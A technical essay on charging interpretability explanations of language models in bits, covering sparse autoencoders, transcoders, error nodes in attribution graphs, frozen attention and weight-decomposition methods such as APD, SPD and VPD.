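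Researchers have defended the zero baseline by pointing out that it doesn't change the ranking of SAEs at the same place in the same network, because the measure then only rescales the loss. But to count bits, we need the increase in loss itself, which is the missing percentage multiplied by the gap between the baseline loss and the original loss. A paper that reports only the percentage leaves out both of those losses.

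### Training compute as a unit

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues tried measuring error in a different unit, the amount of compute used in training. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of OpenAI models up to GPT-4, and the largest SAE had 16 million features. According to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), putting an SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

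The conversion uses a scaling curve, which relates a model's loss to its training compute. These curves are fairly flat, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. For example, if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token would have had a loss of 2.24 with a tenth of the compute. That increase of 0.24 nats, or 0.35 bits, per token is equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute.

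Lucius Bushnaq, who later led the work on splitting language model weights, used this result to criticise how the field reported progress. He argued that putting a single state-of-the-art SAE into the residual stream usually leaves a model no better than one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute, and that studying circuits requires SAEs at several layers at once. He thought many people didn't realise this because papers reported losses on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements in loss are the hardest to achieve. He considered reporting loss recovered even worse, because readers can't interpret it without knowing the original loss and the baseline.

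Most of those who replied agreed with the criticism of loss recovered. One suggested that GPT-2 would probably recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss by that measure, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. They were less sure about the alternative. One researcher preferred to report the change in loss directly, because fitting a scaling curve precisely enough is difficult and requires a series of smaller models of the same kind. Another expected SAEs to be useful despite the increase in loss and wanted to judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

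Common predictions are easy, and a small part of a strong model might be enough to get most of them roughly right. The same KL divergence could then mean that a replacement has lost much more of the mechanism in GPT-4 than in GPT-2.

This seems right, but changing the unit won't fix the problem. A KL charge counts the bits needed to recover the original's choice of tokens, and half a nat is 0.72 bits whether the original loss was 1.5 or 4.5. To charge for missing mechanisms, we need a target that includes them, such as the functions of the components. We also can't add training compute to the sum, because it isn't part of any message, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute may take as many bits to send as one trained with all of it. Recent papers such as *VASAE* and *SharedSAE* have gone back to losses and KL divergence. The compute comparison is now mainly of historical interest,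 though it still shows that a fraction of a bit per token can represent a large part of what a model learned.

### Errors of the same size with different effects

If every error of a given size changed the outputs equally, we could estimate KL divergence from FVU. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors behave like random ones by replacing GPT-2's activations with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the true activation. In the residual stream, the reconstruction raised KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. He called the errors pathological because the SAEs seemed to miss exactly what the network needed.

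Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment and got the same result, but they questioned the comparison. GPT-2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction consists largely of changes that never occur in practice, and these affect the network's output less. For a fairer baseline, they took the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same covariance, and moved the original activation that far in that direction. This removed most of the gap. At layer 6, SAEs with various values of L0 had almost the same KL divergence as the new baseline, but the match was less close at other layers, which Lee and Heimersheim do not explain.

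Their result makes SAE errors look less peculiar, but it doesn't change the KL divergence measured when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. An error in a direction that the network uses still adds several times as many bits as an error of equal length in an arbitrary direction, even though the two contribute equally to FVU.

The errors of a given SAE are somewhat regular. Shi and colleagues report that when Engels and colleagues put the linearly predictable part of the error and the remaining part into the network separately, each raised the loss in proportion to its size. An account of the outputs therefore has to include both parts.

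Training can make the size of an error differ much more from its effect on the outputs. An end-to-end SAE learns to keep the KL divergence low rather than to reconstruct the activations closely. According to Lee and Heimersheim, such SAEs generally have large errors in the activations but small ones in the outputs. When the researchers lengthened the error at layer 6 of GPT-2, the divergence stayed low until the error was about 50 units long and then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average. The Gaussian charge would count all of an end-to-end SAE's error in the activations, while the KL charge would count very little of it.

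Ordinary SAEs have the opposite problem, because they use features to represent variance that doesn't affect the outputs. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the network's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE used two. With 768 coordinates of 8 bits each, the decoder directions of those 593 features take about 3.6 million bits. Those bits may be worth sending if the goal is to reconstruct the activations, but they add almost nothing to a reconstruction of the model's predictions.

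A small part of the variance in activations can also have most of the effect on a model's outputs. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in a language model's activations that make it more likely to produce particular words, immediately or later. Combinations of 16 such directions captured only about 6 to 7% of the variance in the vectors for various concepts. When the researchers swapped this part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. An explanation that left out only this small part would have an FVU of about 0.07 on those vectors, yet it would miss most of what affects the answers. Nobody seems to have checked whether SAEs leave this part out. The model is proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

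### Neurons against transcoders

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a cruder substitute, the network's own neurons. They counted each MLP neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative, kept the 32, 64 or 128 most active at each token, and set the rest to zero. This worked poorly for Gemma 3 4B, giving a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. Ameisen and colleagues had also found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures.

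Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a trained linear map to each layer,

ŷ = Wy + b,

where y is the output of the remaining neurons. W starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. They trained the maps for 10,000 steps on web text to reduce the FVU at each layer and the KL divergence from the original model. Some versions also had a shortcut, a second linear map straight from the MLP's input to its output, and the most elaborate added a separate small correction for each active neuron. They tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and evaluated published transcoders on the same kind of text:

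| Substitute for the MLPs | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | highest | high |
| Neurons and linear map | higher than transcoders | lower than transcoders |
| Neurons, linear map and shortcut | lower than with the map alone | lower than transcoders, but no better than with the map alone |
| Transcoders | lower than neurons with the map alone | higher than any trained version of the neurons |

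They write that the additional terms close some of the gap in FVU for Gemma 3 4B. In their summary across models, the version with the shortcut has a lower FVU than the transcoders, so neurons can do better on both measures. They publish the KL values only as curves, so readers have to estimate the difference in bits from the plots.

The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because their linear maps were trained partly to reduce KL divergence and the transcoders received no such correction. Some of the difference may come from this training objective. A fairer test would give the transcoders a linear map trained in the same way. Gemma 3 is also a difficult case, since its transcoders have a higher KL divergence than those for Llama and Qwen at a similar L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski link this to an extra normalisation step after each MLP.

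Other results in the paper better support their conclusion that transcoders learn structure irrelevant to the network's behaviour. With the training objective unchanged, adding the shortcut lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. They also compared Jacobians, which Olah had used to correct his transcoder. This test involved no KL training. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that closely resembled individual neurons reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

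We can estimate the other part of the message from the sizes of the models. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, activations of 2,560 numbers and 10,240 neurons in each MLP. The transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski list for it have 262,144 features each. At 8 bits per number, and leaving out biases and thresholds, the MLPs and their substitutes take:

| What the receiver gets | Numbers to send | Bits |
|---|---|---|
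| Original MLPs | 34 × 3 × 2,560 × 10,240 ≈ 2.7 billion | 21 billion |
| Neurons with a separate linear map | 2.7 billion + 34 × 2,560² ≈ 2.9 billion | 23 billion |
| Transcoders | 34 × 2 × 2,560 × 262,144 ≈ 45.6 billion | 365 billion |

The transcoders take about 16 times as many bits as the neurons with their linear maps and have a higher KL divergence, so the neurons give the shorter message for any length of text. The original MLPs take fewer bits than either and leave no error. Since the neurons don't save bits, someone who chooses them over the original MLPs must value having only 32 to 128 active features per token to inspect in each layer.

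The transcoders have an advantage that this sum doesn't measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to common two-word phrases such as "social security". They picked the best feature for each of 1,500 phrases and checked whether the passage that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases with the transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, and almost never with the neurons. A researcher who needs a readable feature for a particular phrase may prefer the transcoders, even though they take more bits and change the predictions more.

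## Charging for error nodes in circuits and attribution graphs

The KL charge applies when a replacement model's predictions differ from the original's. Researchers who trace circuits usually add error nodes to remove any difference, so the KL charge is zero. But an error node is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that no feature explains, and a receiver needs those numbers to reproduce the original's predictions exactly.

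### Feature circuits

The practice goes back to *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and an error vector. The error held between 1% and 15% of the variance. They treated each feature as a node in the network's computation, and each error vector as one more node. This leaves the computation unchanged, because the reconstruction and the error add up to the original activation.

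A circuit, in their sense, is a small set of these nodes that accounts for some behaviour. One behaviour they studied was the agreement of verbs with their subjects. After "The teacher" the network should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The teachers" the reverse. The effect of a node is how much this preference changes when the node takes the value it has for the other sentence. Marks and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, since testing every node separately would take too long, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold. They scored the resulting circuit C by

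faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average preference for the right verb form. For m(C) they fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value, for m(∅) they fixed all nodes, and m(M) comes from the full network.

Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes had a faithfulness above one half, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to reach one half. The circuit interpreted in detail, for sentences with a relative clause such as "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The faithfulness measurements also left the first layers intact, so a receiver would get those layers without a charge in bits.

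Marks and colleagues warn that error nodes can't fairly be compared with neurons, because each error node is a whole vector. In bits, the difference is large. Their dictionaries have 32,768 features, so naming a feature takes 15 bits, and its value takes another 7, as in the GPT-2 example. If all 86 nodes were features, the circuit would take about 1,900 bits. A single error vector has 512 numbers, so at 5 bits per number it takes 2,560 bits, more than all 86 features together.

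The circuits also depend on these vectors. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the network's performance on the task dropped severely, and adding more features to the circuit could not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the MLPs and attention components did less damage.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders instead of SAEs and build a separate model for each prompt, which they call a local replacement model. The construction has four steps:

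1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record the output of every MLP, the attention patterns (how much each token takes from each earlier token) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the network divides its activations to keep their size in range).
2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, so that they no longer respond to changes elsewhere.
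4. For every token and layer, subtract the transcoders' output from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant. This constant is the error node.

Freezing makes one feature's influence on another equal to the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. A feature's total input is the sum of these influences from other features, token embeddings and error nodes. An attribution graph shows the influences as edges, and its final node is the score that the network gives to its predicted token.

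The match with the original is exact because step 4 replaces the transcoders' output ŷ with ŷ + (y − ŷ), which equals y whatever ŷ is. A transcoder that always returned zero would match equally well, since its error nodes would hold the complete MLP outputs. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the transcoders are any good. The match also holds for only one prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out about the same construction, because the error vectors and attention patterns are recorded on that prompt and no longer apply if a word changes.

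The 50% match that Ameisen and colleagues reported comes from running the transcoders without error nodes or freezing. The transcoder in that test had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. An error of that size in the MLP outputs was thus enough to change half of the predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, their best transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

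We could account for the error nodes in at least five ways: count them as zero bits, report their share of the influence in the graph, count the bits in their vectors, send the original network so that the receiver can compute them, or delete them and charge for the change in output.

### Counting error nodes as free

If error nodes add no bits to an explanation's length and the outputs have to match, the shortest explanation has no features. The error nodes alone reproduce the outputs, and adding a feature only makes the explanation longer.

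*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes the same problem without counting bits. Error nodes make each SAE return exactly what it receives, so errors don't accumulate across many SAEs. But they also let information bypass the SAE's features, which would otherwise have to carry all of it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* goes further and argues that black-box nodes undermine the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits.

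This is too strong for a graph in which error nodes play a small part, but it fits one of the examples from Ameisen and colleagues. Someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled capital letters and spelling, and the model refuses. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the features behind the refusal can't be traced back to the request. The graph still matches the model's output as exactly as it does for any other prompt, so a bit count that leaves out error nodes would not distinguish this graph from a good one.

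The number of error nodes is not a useful charge either, because it depends on how someone draws the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, merges the error nodes at different positions in a layer into one node. Merging error and input nodes accounts for most of the reduction in graph size at that stage. The merged error node still stands for all the original vectors, so a receiver needs as many bits as before.

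### The share of influence

Marks and colleagues noticed that with better SAEs, a smaller share of the total effect went through error nodes, and suggested using that share to measure an SAE's quality. Ameisen and colleagues define two scores of this kind for attribution graphs. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights.

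The replacement score is the share of path strength, from the input to the predicted token, that never passes through an error node. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It is the share of each node's input that comes from features or token embeddings, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the prediction. (Marks and colleagues use the word completeness differently, for a test of how well the network does without the circuit.)

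Suppose a prediction gets 60% of its input from feature F, 30% from feature G and 10% from an error node. F gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from errors, and G gets 80% from tokens and 20% from errors. The two scores are

replacement = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54,

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.76.

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for a well-explained step even if an earlier step on the same path is unexplained.

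These scores are more informative than an exact match, and they show which prompts a set of transcoders handles badly. But they are shares, so we can't add them to a count of bits, and a higher share does not always mean a smaller error.

One reason is that replacement depends on the length of the paths. For an example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues list a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, against 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shi and colleagues quote the replacement scores as results for the whole 18-layer model, although the original table links them to a single prompt. They suggest that shorter paths have fewer opportunities to meet an error node. A rough calculation supports them. The average path has 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If every step keeps the share given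 by the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about

0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40.

These are close to the reported scores, but the path lengths were reported with a different prompt, so the agreement may be partly luck. Nearly all of the difference in replacement score would then come from path length, and very little from better reconstruction at each step.

Shorter paths are an improvement only if the network itself takes them. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the network does amplify the signal step by step, the shorter graph is unfaithful. In the hand-built two-layer network from the section on targets, the cross-layer transcoder skipped the second layer and left no residual,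 so its replacement score would be 1.

A second reason is that a method can raise its score by using more features. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, each with 32,768 features per layer. They differ in how they decide which features are active. JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in each of the 36 layers, and Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest over all layers together. Cross-Layer BatchTopK chooses among many tokens at once during training and uses thresholds afterwards. The scores are averages over the same 100 prompts:

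| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 | 20,400 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 | 5,900 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 | 2,200 |

JumpReLU has the second-best scores despite having the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give the graph more paths that avoid the error nodes.

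The last column is our own rough estimate of how many more bits each method needs than Cross-Layer TopK to convey all the MLP outputs exactly. We count 22 bits per active feature and use the Gaussian formula for the residual, with 4,096 coordinates per layer and the average FVU in every layer. JumpReLU needs about 2,000 extra bits for its features and 18,400 for its larger residual. Below the top row, the order by bits is the reverse of the order by replacement score, although BatchTopK and Per-Layer TopK nearly tie on that score.

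The extreme case is an attribution graph built from the original MLP neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski built such graphs, and note that the replacement score reaches 1.0 when the graph keeps every neuron. That graph has no error nodes. If explanations were judged by replacement score alone, it would be the best possible one, but Gemma 3 4B has about 348,000 MLP neurons, and listing their values at 8 bits each takes 2.8 million bits per token. With a more practical 10 to 100 features per token, Google's published transcoders scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not.

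Scores from different prompts are also hard to compare. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rose as conversations went from two turns to six, and leaves the reason to future work. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompts and the same number of active features, and even then it gives only a ranking, not the number of bits to add for error.

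### Bits for the error vectors

For an actual price, we can count the bits that a receiver needs to reproduce the local replacement model. Take a prompt of ten tokens and a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. There is one error node for every token and layer, so there are 120 of them. Suppose the finished graph shows 200 features. At 21.6 bits each, the figure from the GPT-2 dictionary, the features take

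200 × 21.6 = 4,320 bits.

We also assume 5 bits for each number in an error vector. This is about what the Gaussian code needed for the residual of the GPT-2 SAE. The error vectors then take

120 × 768 × 5 = 460,800 bits.

The errors take more than 100 times as many bits as the features the graph displays. Even at 1 bit per number, the error vectors would take 92,000 bits, or 21 times as many as the features.

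The graph shows only 200 features because researchers prune it. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine tenths of the nodes and keep those responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the prediction. To match the model exactly, the receiver also needs the pruned features' contribution. If 65 features were active at each of the 120 places, as in the GPT-2 SAE, sending all 7,800 would take about 168,000 bits. The sender could leave out the pruned features, but the error vectors would then have to include their contribution.

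Pruning therefore makes a graph easier to read but increases the number of bits needed once error is counted. In one example published by Ameisen and colleagues, a graph for completing an acronym has 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87 at a mild pruning setting, 55 nodes and 0.70 at the default, and 27 nodes and 0.58 at the strictest. Their scores treat pruned nodes as errors. At about 22 bits per feature, going from 236 nodes to 55 saves roughly 4,000 bits if all the nodes are features, which is less than it takes to encode two error vectors of 768 numbers.

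The edges may also need bits. A receiver can compute them from the transcoders and the frozen attention patterns, but not from the drawing alone. A graph of 200 features has up to 19,900 edges, whose weights take about 139,000 bits at 7 bits each. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruned graphs often have tens of thousands of edges, so this many edges is plausible.

### Sending the network instead

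The error vectors differ from prompt to prompt, but the original network can compute all of them. At 8 bits per weight it takes 992 million bits, so it becomes the shorter message after

992 million / 460,800 ≈ 2,150 prompts.

Once a receiver has the network and the transcoders, she can calculate the errors on any prompt. She can also calculate which features are active and how they influence one another, so the graph no longer saves any bits. The number of bits charged for an error node therefore has an upper limit. Over a few prompts, the limit is the number of bits needed to send the error vector. Over thousands of prompts, it is each prompt's share of the bits needed to send the network.

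Feature circuits reach this ceiling immediately. Marks and colleagues recompute the error vectors for every sentence instead of storing them as constants, and recomputing them requires the original network's activations. Anyone who runs such a circuit on a new sentence therefore already has the network, and the 86 nodes identify which parts of it to look at.

So far we have assumed that the receiver already has the transcoders. If the sender has to include them, sending the network itself usually takes fewer bits, even for a single prompt. Suppose there are twelve transcoders with 25,000 features each, and every feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction of 768 numbers each. At 8 bits per number, the transcoders take 3.7 billion bits, almost four times as many as the network. Cross-layer transcoders are larger still, because each feature has a separate decoder direction for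 every layer it writes to. By our calculation, the ones that Zhuo and colleagues trained contain about 94 billion numbers each, while the network they explain has about 8 billion weights.

### Frozen attention

The error nodes cover only what the transcoders fail to reconstruct. The local replacement model also takes its attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original network, and neither the replacement score nor the completeness score counts these as unexplained. A path through frozen attention therefore counts as fully explained if it contains no error node.

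Ameisen and colleagues describe cases in which this hides the interesting part of the computation, and they say that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" the first time. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

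We can charge for the patterns in the same way as for the error vectors. In a ten-token prompt, each token divides its attention among itself and the earlier tokens, and the shares sum to 1. The first token has no choice, the second has one free number and the tenth has nine, which makes 45 free numbers for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component). The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. It also normalises its activations 25 times per token. With 8 bits per attention number and 16 per denominator, the full account for our prompt is:

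| Part of the message | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Features shown in the graph | 200 × 21.6 | 4,320 |
| Error vectors | 120 × 768 × 5 | 460,800 |
| Attention patterns | 144 × 45 × 8 | 51,840 |
| Normalisation denominators | 250 × 16 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 520,960 |

The features that a reader sees make up less than 1% of the total. The attention patterns, which appear in neither score, take 12 times as many bits as the features.

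The patterns also grow with the square of the prompt's length, while the error vectors grow in proportion to it. The two take the same number of bits at 81 tokens. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the longest that GPT-2 accepts, the patterns take about 600 million bits and the error vectors 47 million. A better code would shorten the patterns considerably, since most attention weights are close to zero, but the reduction would have to be very large before we could leave the patterns out.

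Charging for attention also changes the comparison with the network. The local replacement model uses the original's embeddings and the attention weights that carry information between tokens, so its receiver already has those. She lacks only the MLPs and the query and key weights, from which the network computes its attention patterns. In GPT-2, these missing parts have about 71 million weights and take 566 million bits. The frozen and error items take 517,000 bits per prompt, so sending the missing weights takes fewer bits after about 1,100 ten-token prompts, instead of 2,150.

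Some attention patterns might not need to be sent for every prompt. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) trains a network with the same number of layers and heads as the smallest GPT-2, and partway through training replaces the attention of some heads with fixed patterns. A pattern that doesn't depend on the text has to be sent only once. Other researchers are trying to explain the patterns with features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, can now draw graphs for a small Qwen model in which attention has its own sparse features, developed by OpenMOSS. It also traces which features caused one token to attend to another. This could make attention part of the explanation, but the attention features and whatever they miss would have to be charged for, just as the transcoders' features and errors are.

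### Deleting the error nodes

The remaining option is to remove the error nodes, let the replacement run by itself and charge for the change in its output. Only the features can then contribute to the result, and the charge is larger for errors that affect the output more. In the feature circuits, a residual-stream error vector and an MLP error vector have the same number of coordinates, so they take the same number of bits at equal precision, but removing the residual-stream errors did much more damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* found the same for a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B, where performance collapsed completely without the residual-stream error nodes.

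On a single prompt in GPT-2, however, correcting the replacement's prediction never takes more than about 17 bits, no matter how wrong it is. The sender can use one bit to announce whether she will use the replacement's probabilities or name the next token outright, and naming the token takes 15.6 bits. The error vectors for the same prompt take 461,000 bits. A researcher who deletes the error nodes and reports the change in one prediction has therefore switched to a much easier target.

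Deleting the error nodes makes more sense over many prompts, where the small charges add up. The total is then the KL charge for a complete replacement, which suits the claim that the features reproduce the network's predictions. To claim that a graph accounts for the computation on a particular prompt, we need the longer message, which includes either the error vectors and attention patterns or the network that computes them.

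Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs describe the model with error nodes included, but the 50% agreement was measured without them, so it can't be used as the error of any particular graph.

### What a graph is still good for

None of these ways of counting bits for error nodes makes an attribution graph a short description of the network's computation. Its value has to come from the hypotheses that readers can draw from it and test on the original network.

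In one such test, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one group of features computing the last digit and another estimating the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicted. On 20 prompts, they also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

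They point out that freezing the attention patterns in the experiment almost guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph, so the real test is whether the effects further along the path match too.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) let attention change in response to their interventions. They started from the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin", and sorted the features in its attribution graph into labelled groups such as "Texas" and "capital". Then they took prompts about cities in the 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Texas. This changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states. Intervening on random features from the same layers never did so, and intervening on the features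 with the most influence in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels, did so for at most 6 states.

The last result is further evidence against basing the charge on influence, since a feature's influence was a poor guide to whether changing it would have the intended effect. Replacement scores were not much better. The automatic grouping kept 458 features and had a replacement score of 0.53. A grouping by hand kept 21 features and scored only 0.30, but interventions using it redirected the answer almost as often, for 38 states. Describing 21 features takes fewer bits, so the hand grouping is clearly the better choice for this purpose. The comparison is limited, though, because only the Dallas graph had been grouped by hand, so the features for the other states came from the automatic method in both cases.

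The method worked less well elsewhere. Birardi and Paulo redirected 78% of answers about book authors but only 19% of those about painters. According to Shi and colleagues, the Anthropic team judged that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have since replicated and extended the method, so more such judgments should become available.

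If we want to measure this use in bits, the target should be the results of experiments and not the activations on the unchanged prompt. The receiver would want to know how the network responds when someone changes a feature, and the graph would earn credit for every bit it saves in describing the response. Ameisen and colleagues give a figure that lets us estimate the saving. One layer after a change, the local replacement model's prediction of the resulting shift in activations has a normalised squared error of about 0.4. By the Gaussian formula this saves

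½ log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 0.66 bits per coordinate.

The errors grow quickly over further layers, and once the normalised error reaches 1 the prediction saves no bits. Part of the problem may be that the error nodes stay constant when someone changes a feature, whereas the transcoders' errors would be different on the changed activations.

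## Charging for what a decomposition of the weights leaves out

SAEs and transcoders are new parts that researchers fit to a network's activations. Other methods split the weights themselves into components that add up to the original weights, and only a few components matter on any one input. An explanation of a particular prediction uses only those few. Leaving out the rest introduces error to charge for, even though all the components together would restore the network.

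*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. A component in APD has a value for every weight in the network, though most can be zero. The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. It responds to one direction in a layer's input and produces output along one direction. A matrix of rank r is the sum of r such products.

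### The description length behind the method

Suppose there are C components, and the sender states how strongly each one affects the output on a given input, with α bits of precision. A dense code lists all the values and takes Cα bits. A sparse code lists only the components that have an effect, and takes

(number of active components) × (α + log₂ C) bits,

which has the same form as the bound for an SAE's feature list. With 10,000 components, 200 of them active and α = 7, the dense code takes 70,000 bits and the sparse code about 4,060.

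The sender can save more bits by merging components that act together. Two separate rank-one components take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits when both are active. If they are merged into one component of rank two, the sender names only one component, which takes log₂ C + 2α bits. In our example that saves 13.3 bits each time. But when only one of the two would have been active, the merged component takes 7 bits more, because the sender has to give two values. If the two are active equally often, merging saves bits overall once they are active together in a little more than half of each one's activations.

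Allowing components of any rank, the description length for one input is

L = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank), summed over the active components,

where the rank is the total over all of a component's matrices. Merging everything is the best choice when α is zero, and a very large α keeps every component at rank one. α therefore sets how finely the method divides the network.

The full idealised loss adds a penalty for components that don't sum to the original weights:

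(squared difference from the original weights) + β × (number active) + α × (total rank of the active components).

β absorbs the factor log₂ C. The last two terms began as counts of bits, but the first is in squared units of weight, and the derivation never converts it to bits. No term covers stating the components themselves, or changes in the output. The derivation doesn't need a term for output changes because every component with any effect is on the list, so leaving out the rest changes nothing, though this is rarely exactly true in a trained network.

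### From the ideal loss to a trainable one

Gradient descent can't minimise a count or a rank directly, so APD replaces both. In place of the count, it estimates each component's effect from gradients, runs the network with only a fixed number of the strongest components, and penalises the difference between this output and the original network's. This is APD's "minimality" term, but it measures output error, and the researcher chooses the number of active components. APD replaces rank with a sum of powers of the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along its main directions. This sum falls when a component acts along fewer directions, but also when the component shrinks.

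The side effect appeared in a toy network that compresses five inputs into two numbers. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too small. In a larger version, with 40 inputs and ten numbers, they were about 6% too small.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) removed the cause of the size error, the penalty on rank, by making every component a rank-one matrix in a single layer. In the same two networks, their method, SPD, found components within about 1% of the right size. SPD also doesn't fix the number of active components. Instead, a small trained function gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A component with importance 1 is therefore always kept in full, while one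 with importance 0 may be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. Another penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

The size of that last penalty can change the explanation. One test network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD had split its output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 rank-one components that were active together on nearly every input, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a badly chosen number of active components. When they set SPD's importance penalty too high, SPD also produced roughly one component per function, with larger output errors. The split by function gives shorter lists, so someone who counted only active components would prefer it, but the charge for output error rules it out.

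### Three places for error to hide

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to the 67-million-parameter language model mentioned earlier. All three versions have to deal with the same gaps:

| Possible gap | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that the components don't sum to | squared error | squared error | squared error, and output error when the leftover is removed |
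| Output change when inactive components are removed | all removed at once | random partial removal | random and adversarial partial removal |
| Components that are complex themselves | penalty on singular values | rank fixed at one | rank fixed at one, and a penalty on frequent use |

Only the penalty in the middle row can be in units of information, and only when output change is measured by KL divergence, the number of extra bits described in the section on outputs. VPD uses KL divergence throughout. The other penalties are not in units of information, so adding them to the middle one requires choosing a conversion factor.

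Fixing the rank at one doesn't fully resolve the case in the last row, because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs, for instance one when the input points along the matrix's input direction and another when it points the opposite way. VPD therefore charges a component that is active on s tokens of a batch about s × log₂(1 + s). One component active on 1,000 tokens is charged 9,967 units, while two components active on 500 tokens each are charged 8,969 in total, so splitting the component lowers the charge.

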